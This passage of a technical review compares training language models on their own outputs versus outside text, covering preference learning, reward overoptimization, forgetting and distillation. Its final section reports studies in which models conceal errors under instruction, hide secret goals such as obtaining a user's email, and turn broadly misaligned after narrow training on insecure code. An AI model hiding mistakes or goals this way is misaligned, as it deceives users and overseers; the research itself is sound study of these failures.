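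The example also treats the three answers as unrelated, whereas a language model generalizes from one answer to another. Song and colleagues simulated both situations. When 100 answers shared 16 features and the data covered half of them, DPO and online reinforcement learning both raised the probability of the best answer, which wasn't in the data. When 500 answers had nothing in common, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen ones, although it had no information about their quality.

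The HyPO method uses fresh answers without labeling them, applying the DPO loss to stored pairs and the KL penalty to fresh answers. On a summarization task with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries to the reference summaries 50.5 percent of the time, compared with 44.4 percent for DPO. The KL divergence was 49 for HyPO and 69 for DPO. So fresh answers have some value even without labels, because they help limit drift. HyPO still had a lower win rate than full RLHF, which suggests that drift explains only part of the difference between DPO and RLHF.

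### How much exploration is necessary

The greedy learner in the earlier two-option example could give up on the better option forever. We might therefore expect preference learning to need deliberate exploration, such as a bonus for answers whose quality is uncertain. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that it can do without one. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

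1. Write one answer with the current policy and one with the reference policy.
2. Get a preference between them.
3. Refit the preference model to all comparisons so far.
4. Switch to the policy that is best according to this model, with the usual KL penalty.

Its total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, because the KL penalty keeps the probability of every answer above zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best regularized policy writes each answer at least $e^{-1/\beta}$ times and at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as often as the reference policy. In the three-answer example, it would write C at least once in about 2,700 attempts with $\beta=1$, and at least once in about 22 million with $\beta=0.1$. But the reference policy supplies half the answers, and it still writes C once in a thousand attempts.

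The bound also contains the factor $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 for $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$. Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm only in a simulation with six possible actions and $\beta=1$. Its total shortfall there was slightly higher than with exploration bonuses.

So a developer can skip deliberate exploration if the reference policy already writes good answers reasonably often. The theorem doesn't guarantee finding an excellent answer that the reference policy almost never writes, because it measures the shortfall against the best *regularized* policy, which may hardly ever write that answer either. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, notes that KL-regularized training only changes how often a model gives answers it could already give. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) likewise warns that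 online preference learning isn't enough by itself when the model rarely produces the desired behavior.

Kang also measures whether the reward model ranks the best answer first. If that answer leads all others by a fixed margin, the greedy method's total expected loss stays below a constant however long it runs. But comparisons from the reference policy alone also do very well here, since the expected loss falls exponentially as their number grows. Someone who only wants a reward model to pick the best of many samples may therefore gain little from fresh answers.

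Kim and colleagues find that repeatedly collecting fresh answers and labeling them has a large advantage for training the whole policy. After one round, the policy writes more answers like those of the target policy, so the next comparisons are more informative. Suppose the coverage factor is 1,000, the policy's parameters start 5 units from the target, and we want to get within 0.1. Leaving out constants and minor factors, training on comparisons of the initial policy's answers takes about 100,000 labels, while on-policy DPO takes about 3,900. Both methods need on the order of 1,000 labels before the learner makes any progress. The theory assumes a simple class of policies and labels that follow one fixed preference model.

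Well-chosen stored answers can make up much of this difference. In another method from the same paper, half of the comparisons use answers selected before training because they are informative about the reward. Two rounds are then enough, and the bound no longer includes the coverage factor.

### Fresh answers without new human judgments

Experiments had shown an advantage for online methods before theorists explained it. In *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for this advantage and concluded that on-policy sampling was essential. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar and colleagues recommended combining fresh answers with losses that lower the probability of bad answers.

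These results are puzzling when the only human labels are the stored ones. A reward model fitted to 50,000 comparisons contains no more information about human preferences than the comparisons do, and using it to score a million new answers adds none. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy if training finds the exact optimum and reward models and policies can represent the same rewards.

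They then compared the two in practice on summarization. Both versions used the DPO loss, started from the same SFT model and took the same number of training steps. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model fitted to the stored comparisons, and trained on the best and worst. Its win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across data sets of different sizes. Online training also improved a model that had already finished DPO on the same human data.

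The usual argument for DAgger doesn't obviously apply here, because an ordinary language model can't delete what it has written. Swamy and colleagues tested other explanations:

- If extra samples simply made training easier, more of them should help. Nearly tripling the training set with new prompts hardly changed the win rate.
- If reward models did better because they learn from more varied data, narrow data should remove the advantage. It remained when all the stored answers came from one model.
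- If online methods kept the policy closer to the reference policy, the choice of penalty should explain the gap. But both versions had the same penalty.

Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. The stored comparisons may be enough to train a decent reward model but not to learn directly how to write summaries. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy whose summaries the reward model scores highly. In support of this, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as larger ones. Reward models also predicted held-out preferences better than DPO policies trained from the same starting model on the same data.

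The explanation predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging an answer is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they used two-word summaries, which require little planning, and the online version gained about one percentage point at most. Second, they scored summaries by their word overlap with a human-written one. A judge then has to know the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. The online version gained nothing in this test. These are good tests because the results could easily have contradicted the prediction, though they cover only one kind of task and one family of models.

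Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, reaches a similar conclusion from experiments with iterative DPO, which trains over several rounds. Zhang finds that a key reason for the method's success is the separate preference model it introduces, and therefore proposes fitting such a model first and then using its predictions to train a policy offline. If this works broadly, some of the benefit that researchers credited to fresh answers came from the separate preference model.

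### Fresh human judgments

A separate judge can also be wrong about answers unlike those in its data, and training then favors the answers it overrates. The first well-known evidence came from games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared one- to two-second clips of the agent's behavior throughout its training. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, and half an hour to five hours of human time was enough for a task.

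Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same volley could go on forever. The early clips showed only beginner's play, and the reward model had captured only part of what makes play good. Comparisons collected later would have included these volleys, and people could have ranked them lower.

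This may not apply to chatbots, because the 2017 agents learned from scratch and had no reference policy, so no KL penalty kept them near behavior the reward model was trained on. A strong enough penalty might have prevented the endless volleys without any new labels, though it would also have limited how much the agents could improve.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the question with language models. *Overoptimization* means that a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls. They used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters, so that they could measure quality at every point. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained against had 70 or 160 million. Each of four rounds went as follows:

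1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model chose the better one.
3. A new small reward model trained on these labels, on a sample from all rounds, or on all labels so far.
4. The policy trained against the small model for 6,000 steps.

In step 4 the answers are fresh but the gold model's labels are not, which separates the two effects. In the first round, the policy collapsed once its KL divergence from the SFT model passed about 200, and its gold scores became negative. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the SFT model still had positive gold scores at that distance, whichever labels the reward model had trained on. One of these reward models used only the latest 1,000 labels, no more than in the first round, so its gain must come from which answers were labeled.

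Keeping all the labels worked best. By the fourth round this meant 4,000 labels instead of 1,000, so both the larger number of labels and the mix of old and new answers could have helped. Separating these two effects would require a comparison with 4,000 labels on the SFT model's answers alone.

The gains shrank with each round and mostly leveled off after three. Some overoptimization remained in every version. Average scores did not show part of it, because the small model's score distribution moved away from the gold model's again as the policy drifted further within a round.

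Fresh labels were also much less useful once a policy had been overoptimized. When each round continued from the last policy, an overoptimized policy failed to recover even though its reward model had new labels. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to the loss of variety in the policy's answers after long training. When the answers are nearly the same, the labeler has little to choose between. Restarting from the SFT model in every round was the most reliable choice.

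These labels came from a model that always rates a given answer the same way. Human raters make mistakes, and a more persuasive policy may lead them to make more, so fresh labels from people would probably help less than these results suggest.

The leveling off doesn't show that the process had converged, either. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues describe iterated RLHF as a case of performative prediction, with the reward model as the deployed model. The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues assumes that the data don't change too sharply when the model changes, but a small change in a reward model can lead to a very different policy. In the three-answer example with $\beta=0.1$, raising C's score from 1.5 to 2 raises its share of the answers from 10 to 94 percent. The experiments used a $\beta$ of only 0.0001. At the exact optimum, a difference of 0.001 between two scores would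 change the odds between the answers by a factor of 22,000. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that further rounds would converge, although they might.

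## Language-model experiments on skill and forgetting

Training a language model on a new task often damages abilities it already had, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. For example, a model trained only on chemistry questions may get better at them but worse at writing code. Standard tests can measure these losses, so researchers can use forgetting to begin studying how on-policy data affect behavior outside the training data. Most comparisons find that models forget less when they train on their own answers than when they train on answers from another source. This is probably because on-policy training usually changes a model less. When it doesn't, the advantage shrinks or disappears.

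### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence between two distributions depends on which of them we average over. If $\pi_T$ is the target, such as a teacher, and $\pi_S$ is the student, then

$$\text{forward KL}=\sum_y \pi_T(y)\log\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_S(y)},\qquad \text{reverse KL}=\sum_y \pi_S(y)\log\frac{\pi_S(y)}{\pi_T(y)}.$$

Forward KL is high when the student rarely gives an answer that the target often gives. Reverse KL is high when the student often gives an answer that the target rarely gives. Suppose a teacher solves a problem by method A or method B equally often and writes nonsense 1 percent of the time. Here are two imperfect students:

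| Student | Method A | Method B | Nonsense | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads out | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Sticks to one method | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The student that covers both methods scores better on forward KL, even though a third of its answers are nonsense, while the one that has almost dropped method B scores better on reverse KL. The peaks of a distribution are its *modes*, so researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking.

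SFT minimizes forward KL because its examples come from the target. RL with a KL penalty minimizes reverse KL to the best policy for its objective because its samples come from the model. We might therefore expect RL to forget more, since a mode-seeking learner easily loses old modes.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested this expectation in a simulation with bell curves. The target had an old peak, standing for prior knowledge, and a new peak, standing for the new task. A learner with only one peak had to move it to learn the new task, and lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, as expected. A learner that started with two peaks lost 0.12 under forward KL and almost nothing under reverse KL. Training with forward KL used samples only from the new peak, which pulled probability away from the old one. Under reverse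 KL, the learner's samples near the old peak already fit the target, so training moved only the other peak. When that other peak started farther from the new task, reverse KL caused forgetting too. Chen and colleagues argue that language models are more like the learner with two peaks.

Reverse KL also has little effect on outputs the student almost never writes. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) derives this from the gradients. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the teacher writes the second one half the time but the student writes it only once in 10,000 times. By the paper's formulas, forward KL pushes up the second token's score more than 500 times as strongly as reverse KL does.

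### The closest way to succeed

Policies that solve the same task perfectly can be at very different distances from the original model. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in three ways, with probabilities of 40, 8 and 2 percent, and wrongly the other half of the time. Idealized RL removes the wrong answers and keeps the proportions of the correct ones, which gives 80, 16 and 4 percent. The new policy is always right, and its KL divergence from the original is $-\ln 0.5=0.69$. If all the demonstrations use the third way, SFT leads toward a policy that uses only that way, which is also always right but has a divergence of $-\ln 0.02=3.91$.

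Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that keeping the proportions is the closest perfect solution. Let $p$ be the original policy and $S$ the set of correct answers. Any policy $q$ that always succeeds satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}\left(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\right)-\log p(S).$$

The last term is the same for every $q$, and the other term is zero only if $q$ keeps the original proportions. They also prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest perfect policy the model can represent. The proof requires conditions that neural networks don't generally meet, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee it.

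Shenfeld and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on math, chemistry or tool use, and a robot model to pick up a can. For RL they used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They rewarded only success and used no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with each method, RL and SFT, and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping older abilities. As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on older tasks hardly changed. The SFT models improved only with a substantial loss of older abilities, especially in math.

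To look for the cause, they used a network small enough to train to convergence. It first learned to recognize clothes and to name any digit with the same parity as a handwritten one, so "2" and "8" were both correct for a 4. It then trained on the digits alone. Across methods and settings, its forgetting of clothes followed a single curve when plotted against $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, the divergence of the new policy from the original one, measured on the new task. The curve explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, and the same kind of curve explained 71 percent in the language models. The size of the change in the network's weights predicted forgetting much less well.

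Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated the correct digit labels closest to the network's original answers and used them for SFT. The network forgot even less than with RL. So fixed labels can preserve old abilities well if they require only the smallest change that solves the task. Human demonstrators have no particular reason to write such labels, whereas a model that samples its own answers gets close to them automatically.

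### Which part of RL matters

RL differs from SFT in more than the source of its answers. It also learns from wrong answers, which some researchers had proposed as the reason it forgets less. A four-way comparison on the chemistry task separated these two features:

| Method | Who writes the answers | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model | Yes | Lower |
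| 1–0 Reinforce | The model | No | Lower |
| SFT | Another model | No | Higher |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | Higher |

1–0 Reinforce is effectively SFT on the model's own fresh answers, keeping only the correct ones. It behaved like GRPO, while SimPO, which compares right and wrong answers from outside the model, behaved like SFT. The difference between GRPO and SFT therefore came from on-policy data rather than from the use of wrong answers.

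Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by removing other parts of RL. Their SFT data came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model | New task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
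| Llama 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty hardly changed the trade-off between learning and forgetting, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, an older method that doesn't compare answers within a group, also kept forgetting mostly low, but REINFORCE often learned less, which may partly explain the low forgetting. On instruction following, the Llama model gained about as much with REINFORCE as with GRPO but lost 7.7 points instead of 3.4, so the choice of RL method has some effect on forgetting.

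Chen and colleagues also trained models on correct answers that the models had written once, before training, and found severe forgetting. When a model instead wrote new answers before each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and did at least about as well on the new task as with ordinary SFT.

A small Llama model trained on general knowledge using the initial model's correct answers ended at a divergence of 39 from its starting point, compared with 4 for GRPO. This is hard to reconcile with the theory. Those answers are samples from the closest perfect solution, so training on them should barely move the model. Overfitting is a likely explanation, since there were at most five stored answers per prompt and a high learning rate can move a model well away from the distribution they came from. A lower rate reduced the forgetting, but the model learned less of the new task.

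KL divergence was also a weaker predictor of forgetting in these experiments. The correlation was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27 percent of the variation. *RL's Razor* measures divergence only on the new task, and *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that staying close to the original model on that task protects an old task only if the two tasks' data are similar enough.

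### The same teacher with different states

In all these comparisons, SFT and RL differ in the behavior they train toward as well as in the states they use. Piskorz and colleagues kept the target fixed by training a 1-billion-parameter student to match an 8-billion-parameter teacher on medical, scientific or arithmetic questions. Either the teacher or the student wrote the training text. They varied the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate separately.

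The best average accuracy was 72 percent after training on the student's text and 73 percent after training on the teacher's. Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. At the lower rate, the average score on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times as high, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points with either model's text. With forward KL, the lower rate prevented most of the forgetting without reducing accuracy on the new task.

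On-policy data did help with harder problems. Students that had learned arithmetic puzzles with three numbers did 10 to 15 percent better on puzzles with four numbers if they had trained on their own text, though this advantage did not reliably last through further training by RL. Answers in the main experiments averaged only about 100 tokens, which leaves little room for errors to compound. On math problems with answers of about 600 tokens, on-policy training with reverse KL did best, but Piskorz and colleagues ran each condition only once.

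These results fit the digit experiment, where fixed labels beat RL once they required a small enough change. A student that copies the same teacher closely will become much the same model whichever text it trains on, whereas RL and SFT on outside demonstrations usually produce different models.

### Correction by a damaged teacher

Nie reports a student that outperformed its teacher. If only the training target mattered, the student should have ended up about as good as the teacher. Nie deliberately damaged a 0.6-billion-parameter model with overly aggressive SFT on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and then used it as the teacher to correct the student's own unfinished answers.

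| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.448 | 0.300 | 0.436 |
| Damaged teacher | 0.420 | 0.245 | 0.364 |
| Student of the damaged teacher | 0.466 | 0.275 | 0.430 |
| Mild SFT | 0.512 | 0.295 | 0.444 |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and MMLU tests general knowledge. Nie's explanation is that a teacher can still choose a good next step in the states the student reaches, even if the teacher's own answers lead to worse states. The noisy-expert theorem of Sriraman and colleagues uses a similar idea.

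A simpler explanation is that the student started from the original model, which was already better than the damaged teacher on all three tests, and changed little. The student gained only 1.8 points over the original on GSM8K and lost a little on the other two tests. Even with all 1,319 questions in the standard GSM8K test, the sampling error of one score would be about 1.4 points. The experiment also used only one small model, and no on-policy method scored higher on GSM8K than mild SFT, which caused no noticeable forgetting.

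The results depended heavily on the form of the correction. In the successful version, the teacher continued the student's text for a short stretch, and the student learned from that continuation. When the student only matched the teacher's next-token probabilities, its GSM8K score fell to 0.040.

### A model as its own teacher

Demonstrations are often available when a good teacher is not. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use on-policy distillation to turn demonstrations into corrections. The student model sees only the prompt, while the teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, also sees an expert's demonstration.

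The model solved 42 percent of a set of tool-use problems without the demonstration and all of them with it. The demonstration also changed the model's behavior less than SFT did. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 with the demonstration and 1.26 after SFT.

| New task | Score before | After SFT | After self-distillation | Older tests after SFT | Older tests after self-distillation |
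|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

The average on the older tests was 65.5 before training, so self-distillation kept almost all of that performance. On tool use, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues also trained students on fixed text from the same demonstration-reading teacher. These students did better than those trained with ordinary SFT but worse than those trained on-policy. The source of the states mattered here, unlike in the main results of Piskorz and colleagues. The reason for the disagreement is unclear because the studies used different model sizes and kinds of teacher, and the tool-use comparison covers only one task.

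Self-distillation depends on how well the model can learn from an example in its prompt. On chemistry, a model with 3 billion parameters did worse with self-distillation than with SFT, but models with 7 billion and 14 billion did 4 and 7 points better. Self-distillation takes about four times as long as SFT. Students also learned to use phrases such as "Based on the text...", although they were given no text to refer to.

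Results for a related method, SDPO, show that on-policy data alone can't prevent forgetting. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one model on math, science, tool use and coding in turn. After the math stage, SDPO had raised the model's score on a math competition from 33 to 56 percent, while GRPO had raised it to 45. By the end of training, SDPO's math score had fallen to 34 percent, and its tool-use score was 10 percent, down from 49 before training. GRPO finished above the original model in every category. Both methods train on the model's own answers, but SDPO's teacher also gets extra information, such as a solution. It may pull the student toward one way of solving a problem when many would work, as demonstrations that always use the rarest correct answer do. Wang and colleagues prove that this generally moves the student farther than its success rate requires.

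### How far a teacher's influence reaches

Training on a narrow set of prompts can change a model broadly. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, used on-policy distillation on math problems in English and tested the students on problems in Chinese, on long chains of problems, and on code. When teacher and student came from the same base model, the student approached the teacher's level on all of them. Problems the teacher never solved in four attempts were as useful for training as problems it always solved, which suggests that students learned how the teacher reasons rather than its answers.

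Teachers from a different base model mostly improved the student on what the training prompts covered. One such teacher was more accurate than a same-origin teacher but produced a much weaker student. Li and colleagues compared the teacher's 16 most likely tokens at each step with the student's. The overlap grew during training with same-origin teachers but stayed flat or shrank with the others, even though both kinds of training minimized the same divergence.

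A teacher's broad influence can also do harm. One teacher was better than its student at math but worse at science, and training on its corrections lowered the student's science scores even when every prompt was about math. Assigning each subject to a separate expert teacher, as developers sometimes do, didn't confine each teacher's influence to its own subject. As one teacher received a larger share of the prompts, the student generally moved toward that teacher's level in every subject. Li and colleagues warn that unwanted behavior could spread in the same way to areas that nobody monitors.

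Other failures happen because the teacher gives bad advice in the states the student reaches. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), one teacher rated overlong, repetitive answers above better ones, so the student learned to write that way. The most capable teacher tested in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) failed because it was too different from the student. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) reports that training can also stall while student and teacher still disagree substantially.

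### Small changes preserve faults too

If on-policy training changes a model less, it should preserve more of the model's existing dispositions, good or bad. A model that flatters its users will probably still do so after RL on math. SFT on demonstrations by a blunter writer might remove the flattery but also damage the model's coding skills.

Piskorz and colleagues ran a harmless version of this test by telling the teacher to reason in Spanish. Under most training methods, students switched to Spanish almost completely, but with on-policy data and reverse KL they largely kept answering in English. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the teacher still assigns a high probability to English when continuing an English text, so the student can match it without switching. This is useful if the Spanish is an unintended effect of the teacher's instructions, but the same training would have failed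 if the developer had wanted Spanish. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues similarly found that self-distillation struggled to teach a model to write out its reasoning, a fundamental change from its usual behavior.

Small changes in a model are only limited evidence that it kept its old dispositions. Li and colleagues' student models changed in subjects they hadn't trained on, so corrections from a closely related teacher can replace old dispositions broadly. An average divergence, like the error rates in DAgger's theorems, can also stay small when behavior in a rare state changes greatly. Suppose a model used to admit its mistakes 99 percent of the time when a user asked about them, and now does so 1 percent of the time. If users ask in one prompt out of 10,000, this reversal adds only 0.00045 to the average KL divergence. Most of the tests in these studies measure skills, and a model could pass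 all of them after such a reversal.

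## Language-model experiments on honesty, safety and values

Only a few experiments compare how training on a model's own text and on text from other sources affects its honesty and safety in situations unlike its training. In one, a model that learned from its own mistakes was less honest under pressure than a model that learned from mistakes from other sources. In others, models that trained on their own answers became harder to talk into harmful behavior. These results conflict less than they seem to, because some of the models learned to repeat their own text, while others had a teacher correct it.

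### Confessing to one's own mistakes

In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to make OpenAI's GPT-4.1 more honest by training it on its own mistakes. They modified *self-report fine-tuning*, a method from the paper *Spilling the Beans*. Each training example is a short conversation in which the model answers a factual question, the user asks whether the answer was truthful, and the model confesses to a wrong answer or stands by a right one. Half of the examples contain wrong answers. Models trained this way also admit to hidden goals in tasks unrelated to factual questions. But the examples also train the model to give the wrong answers, so it makes more factual mistakes afterward.

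Chaurasia and colleagues prepared two versions of the training data:

1. They asked GPT-4.1 each question from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, ten times.
2. They kept the questions it got right 40 to 80 percent of the time.
3. For the on-policy data, they used wrong answers that GPT-4.1 had given to these questions. For the off-policy data, they used wrong options it had never chosen.
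4. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each version, with the same questions, wording and training settings.

The most demanding test of factual answers used 100 new questions. Chaurasia and colleagues presented a right or wrong answer as the model's own, told the model to argue for it and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether the answer had been truthful. They measured *discrimination*, the percentage of wrong answers the model confessed to minus the percentage of right answers it confessed to, so a model that always confesses scores zero.

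| Test | Trained on its own errors | Trained on outside errors | Original GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination under pressure to conceal | 5 | 48 | About 5 |
| Wrong answers to factual questions that the original gets right | 11% | 48% | Near 0% or 9% |
| Disowns a wrong answer of its own | 47% | 27% | Not scored |
| Disowns a wrong answer from outside | 89% | 89% | Not scored |

With about 50 right and 50 wrong answers, each discrimination score has a sampling error of at most about 10 points, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain a 43-point gap. Training on the model's own errors did have some effect. When instructed only to defend their answers, both trained copies kept confessing, while the original model stopped. The copy trained on its own errors failed when it was also instructed to conceal mistakes.

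The gap was even clearer in a task further from the training data. The model acted as a tutor with a secret goal, either to get the user's email address or to get them to visit a link. The copy trained on outside errors nearly always admitted the goal when asked directly, and was the only one that reliably revealed it in answer to open-ended questions.

This honesty came with a large loss of accuracy. On factual questions that the original model answers correctly, the copy trained on outside errors was wrong almost half the time. The copies in this test were trained on free-form answers. Chaurasia and colleagues give two figures for the original model's error rate on these questions, near zero and 9 percent. Depending on the figure used, training on the model's own errors added 11 points or 2, while training on outside errors added at least 39.

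Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations for the difference in honesty, and both failed. One was that a model believes its own wrong answers, so confessing to them doesn't teach it to admit things it knows to be false. If so, training on mistakes the model rarely makes should work better than training on those it makes most often. They trained one model on wrong answers that GPT-4.1 gave 13 percent of the time on average, and another on wrong answers that it gave 65 percent of the time, using equally difficult questions. The two models did about equally well at admitting secret goals, and both did far worse than the model trained on outside errors. Belief could still matter if the important difference is between answers the model sometimes gives and answers it never gives.

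Both copies rejected 89 percent of the wrong answers that came from outside. This counts against the other explanation, that the model had learned only to disown whatever it had said itself, because it should then have been worse at rejecting them. The copy trained on its own errors also disowned its own answers more often than the other copy did, though its honesty transferred less.

Outside errors may change the model more. In the forgetting experiments, models usually stayed closer to their starting point when they trained on their own text. A model has to change more to learn to give an answer it never gave before, and that larger change could produce both the wider honesty and the additional factual errors. Chaurasia and colleagues didn't measure how far each copy had moved from the original. Comparing copies that had moved equally far would test this explanation.

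The comparison is unusually well controlled, but the wrong answer is both part of the state in which the model learns to confess and text that the model learns to write. A DAgger correction would train only the confession. Chaurasia and colleagues say that self-report fine-tuning doesn't work unless the model also trains on the lies, so these two roles are hard to separate. They tested only one model, mostly with a single training run per version, so the result needs replication.

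### Bad answers in the model's own words

Outside text can also spread bad behavior more widely. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly in unrelated conversations, where it may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. One remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behavior look acceptable or expected. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that the resulting model often still behaves badly when a prompt resembles the training instruction, even though it behaves well in ordinary tests.

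Dubiński and colleagues then tested whether the problem shrinks when the bad answers are the model's own. GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B each answered the same 6,000 trivia questions under an instruction to give obviously incorrect answers. The researchers trained each model on its own answers or on the other model's, with the instruction in place. They then asked open-ended questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" and had GPT-4o judge the answers. Similar experiments used insecure code and bad security advice. In some of these, the request included an explanation that the material was for teaching, and in others it included no explanation.

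| Training data | Model | Misaligned after training on its own answers | Misaligned after training on another model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False trivia, with instruction | GPT-4.1 | 11.6% | 21.6% |
| False trivia, with instruction | Qwen3-32B | 12.0% | 12.1% |
| The same, with a stricter filter | Qwen3-32B | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| False trivia, with a longer instruction | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.1% | 18.4% |
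| False trivia, with a longer instruction | Qwen3-32B | 15.1% | 16.1% |
| Insecure code, for teaching | GPT-4.1 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Bad security advice, for teaching | GPT-4.1 | 0% | 11.6% |
| Insecure code, no explanation | GPT-4.1 | 28.7% | 57.7% |
| Bad security advice, no explanation | GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 56.3% |
| Bad security advice, no explanation | Qwen3-32B | 46.4% | 51.4% |

The trivia rows come from tests that repeated the training instruction, and the teaching rows come from tests with a similar explanation. The last three rows come from ordinary questions.

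Filtering may explain one of the two cases in which Qwen3-32B didn't benefit. A model that trains on its own unfiltered answers has almost nothing to learn, so Dubiński and colleagues discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a". This filter passed 22 percent of Qwen's answers and 43 percent of GPT-4.1's, so the Qwen answers that remained were less typical of the model. With the stricter filter, which passed 45 percent of Qwen's answers but only 17 percent of GPT-4.1's, a large gap appeared.

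Dubiński and colleagues also varied the distance in steps. They had five models answer the same trivia questions, then ranked the answers to each question by how probable they were for the model they planned to train. With the instruction in place, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 0.2 percent of the time after training on the most probable answers and 8.7 percent after training on the fourth most probable. For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 2.7 to 15.8 percent. Without the instruction during training, DeepSeek's rate was between 17.9 and 24.9 percent at every step, with no upward trend.

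The answers also differed in content. Asked when the Korean War began, GPT-4.1 wrote 1776 and Qwen3-32B wrote 1953, the year the fighting ended. Learning to state a plausible falsehood may have different effects from learning to state an absurd one, so we can't attribute the whole difference in results to which model wrote the answers.

The advantage of the model's own text was less reliable when nothing explained the bad behavior. With bad security advice, GPT-4.1 behaved worse after training on its own answers than on Qwen's. The rates were also rather unstable. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the insecure-code experiment with another way of producing GPT-4.1's code, the rate for outside code without an explanation fell from 57.7 to 35.8 percent, even though that code came from the same source and only the selection of prompts had changed. A single 20-point gap, like the one for security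 advice, is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

In these cases, text the model wrote may not show how it would respond to the training prompts. GPT-4.1 wrote its insecure code in response to requests for insecure code, and training then paired that code with ordinary programming tasks. A model that normally writes safe code has to change a lot to produce insecure code for those tasks, even if the code is in its own style. When training keeps the original requests, the model already does what the examples show, so it changes less and the bad behavior is less likely to spread.

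### A teacher that grades the student's text

The models in these two studies learned to write the text in their training data. On-policy distillation is closer to DAgger, because the student's text supplies only the states and the teacher supplies the labels.

*Dense, on-policy, or both?* (2026), a study by the AI hosting company Baseten, tested whether a student could absorb general principles this way. The teacher was a copy of the student, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, with a shortened version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models in its prompt. The student was never given the constitution. All the training prompts came from a data set about harms such as violence and privacy violations.

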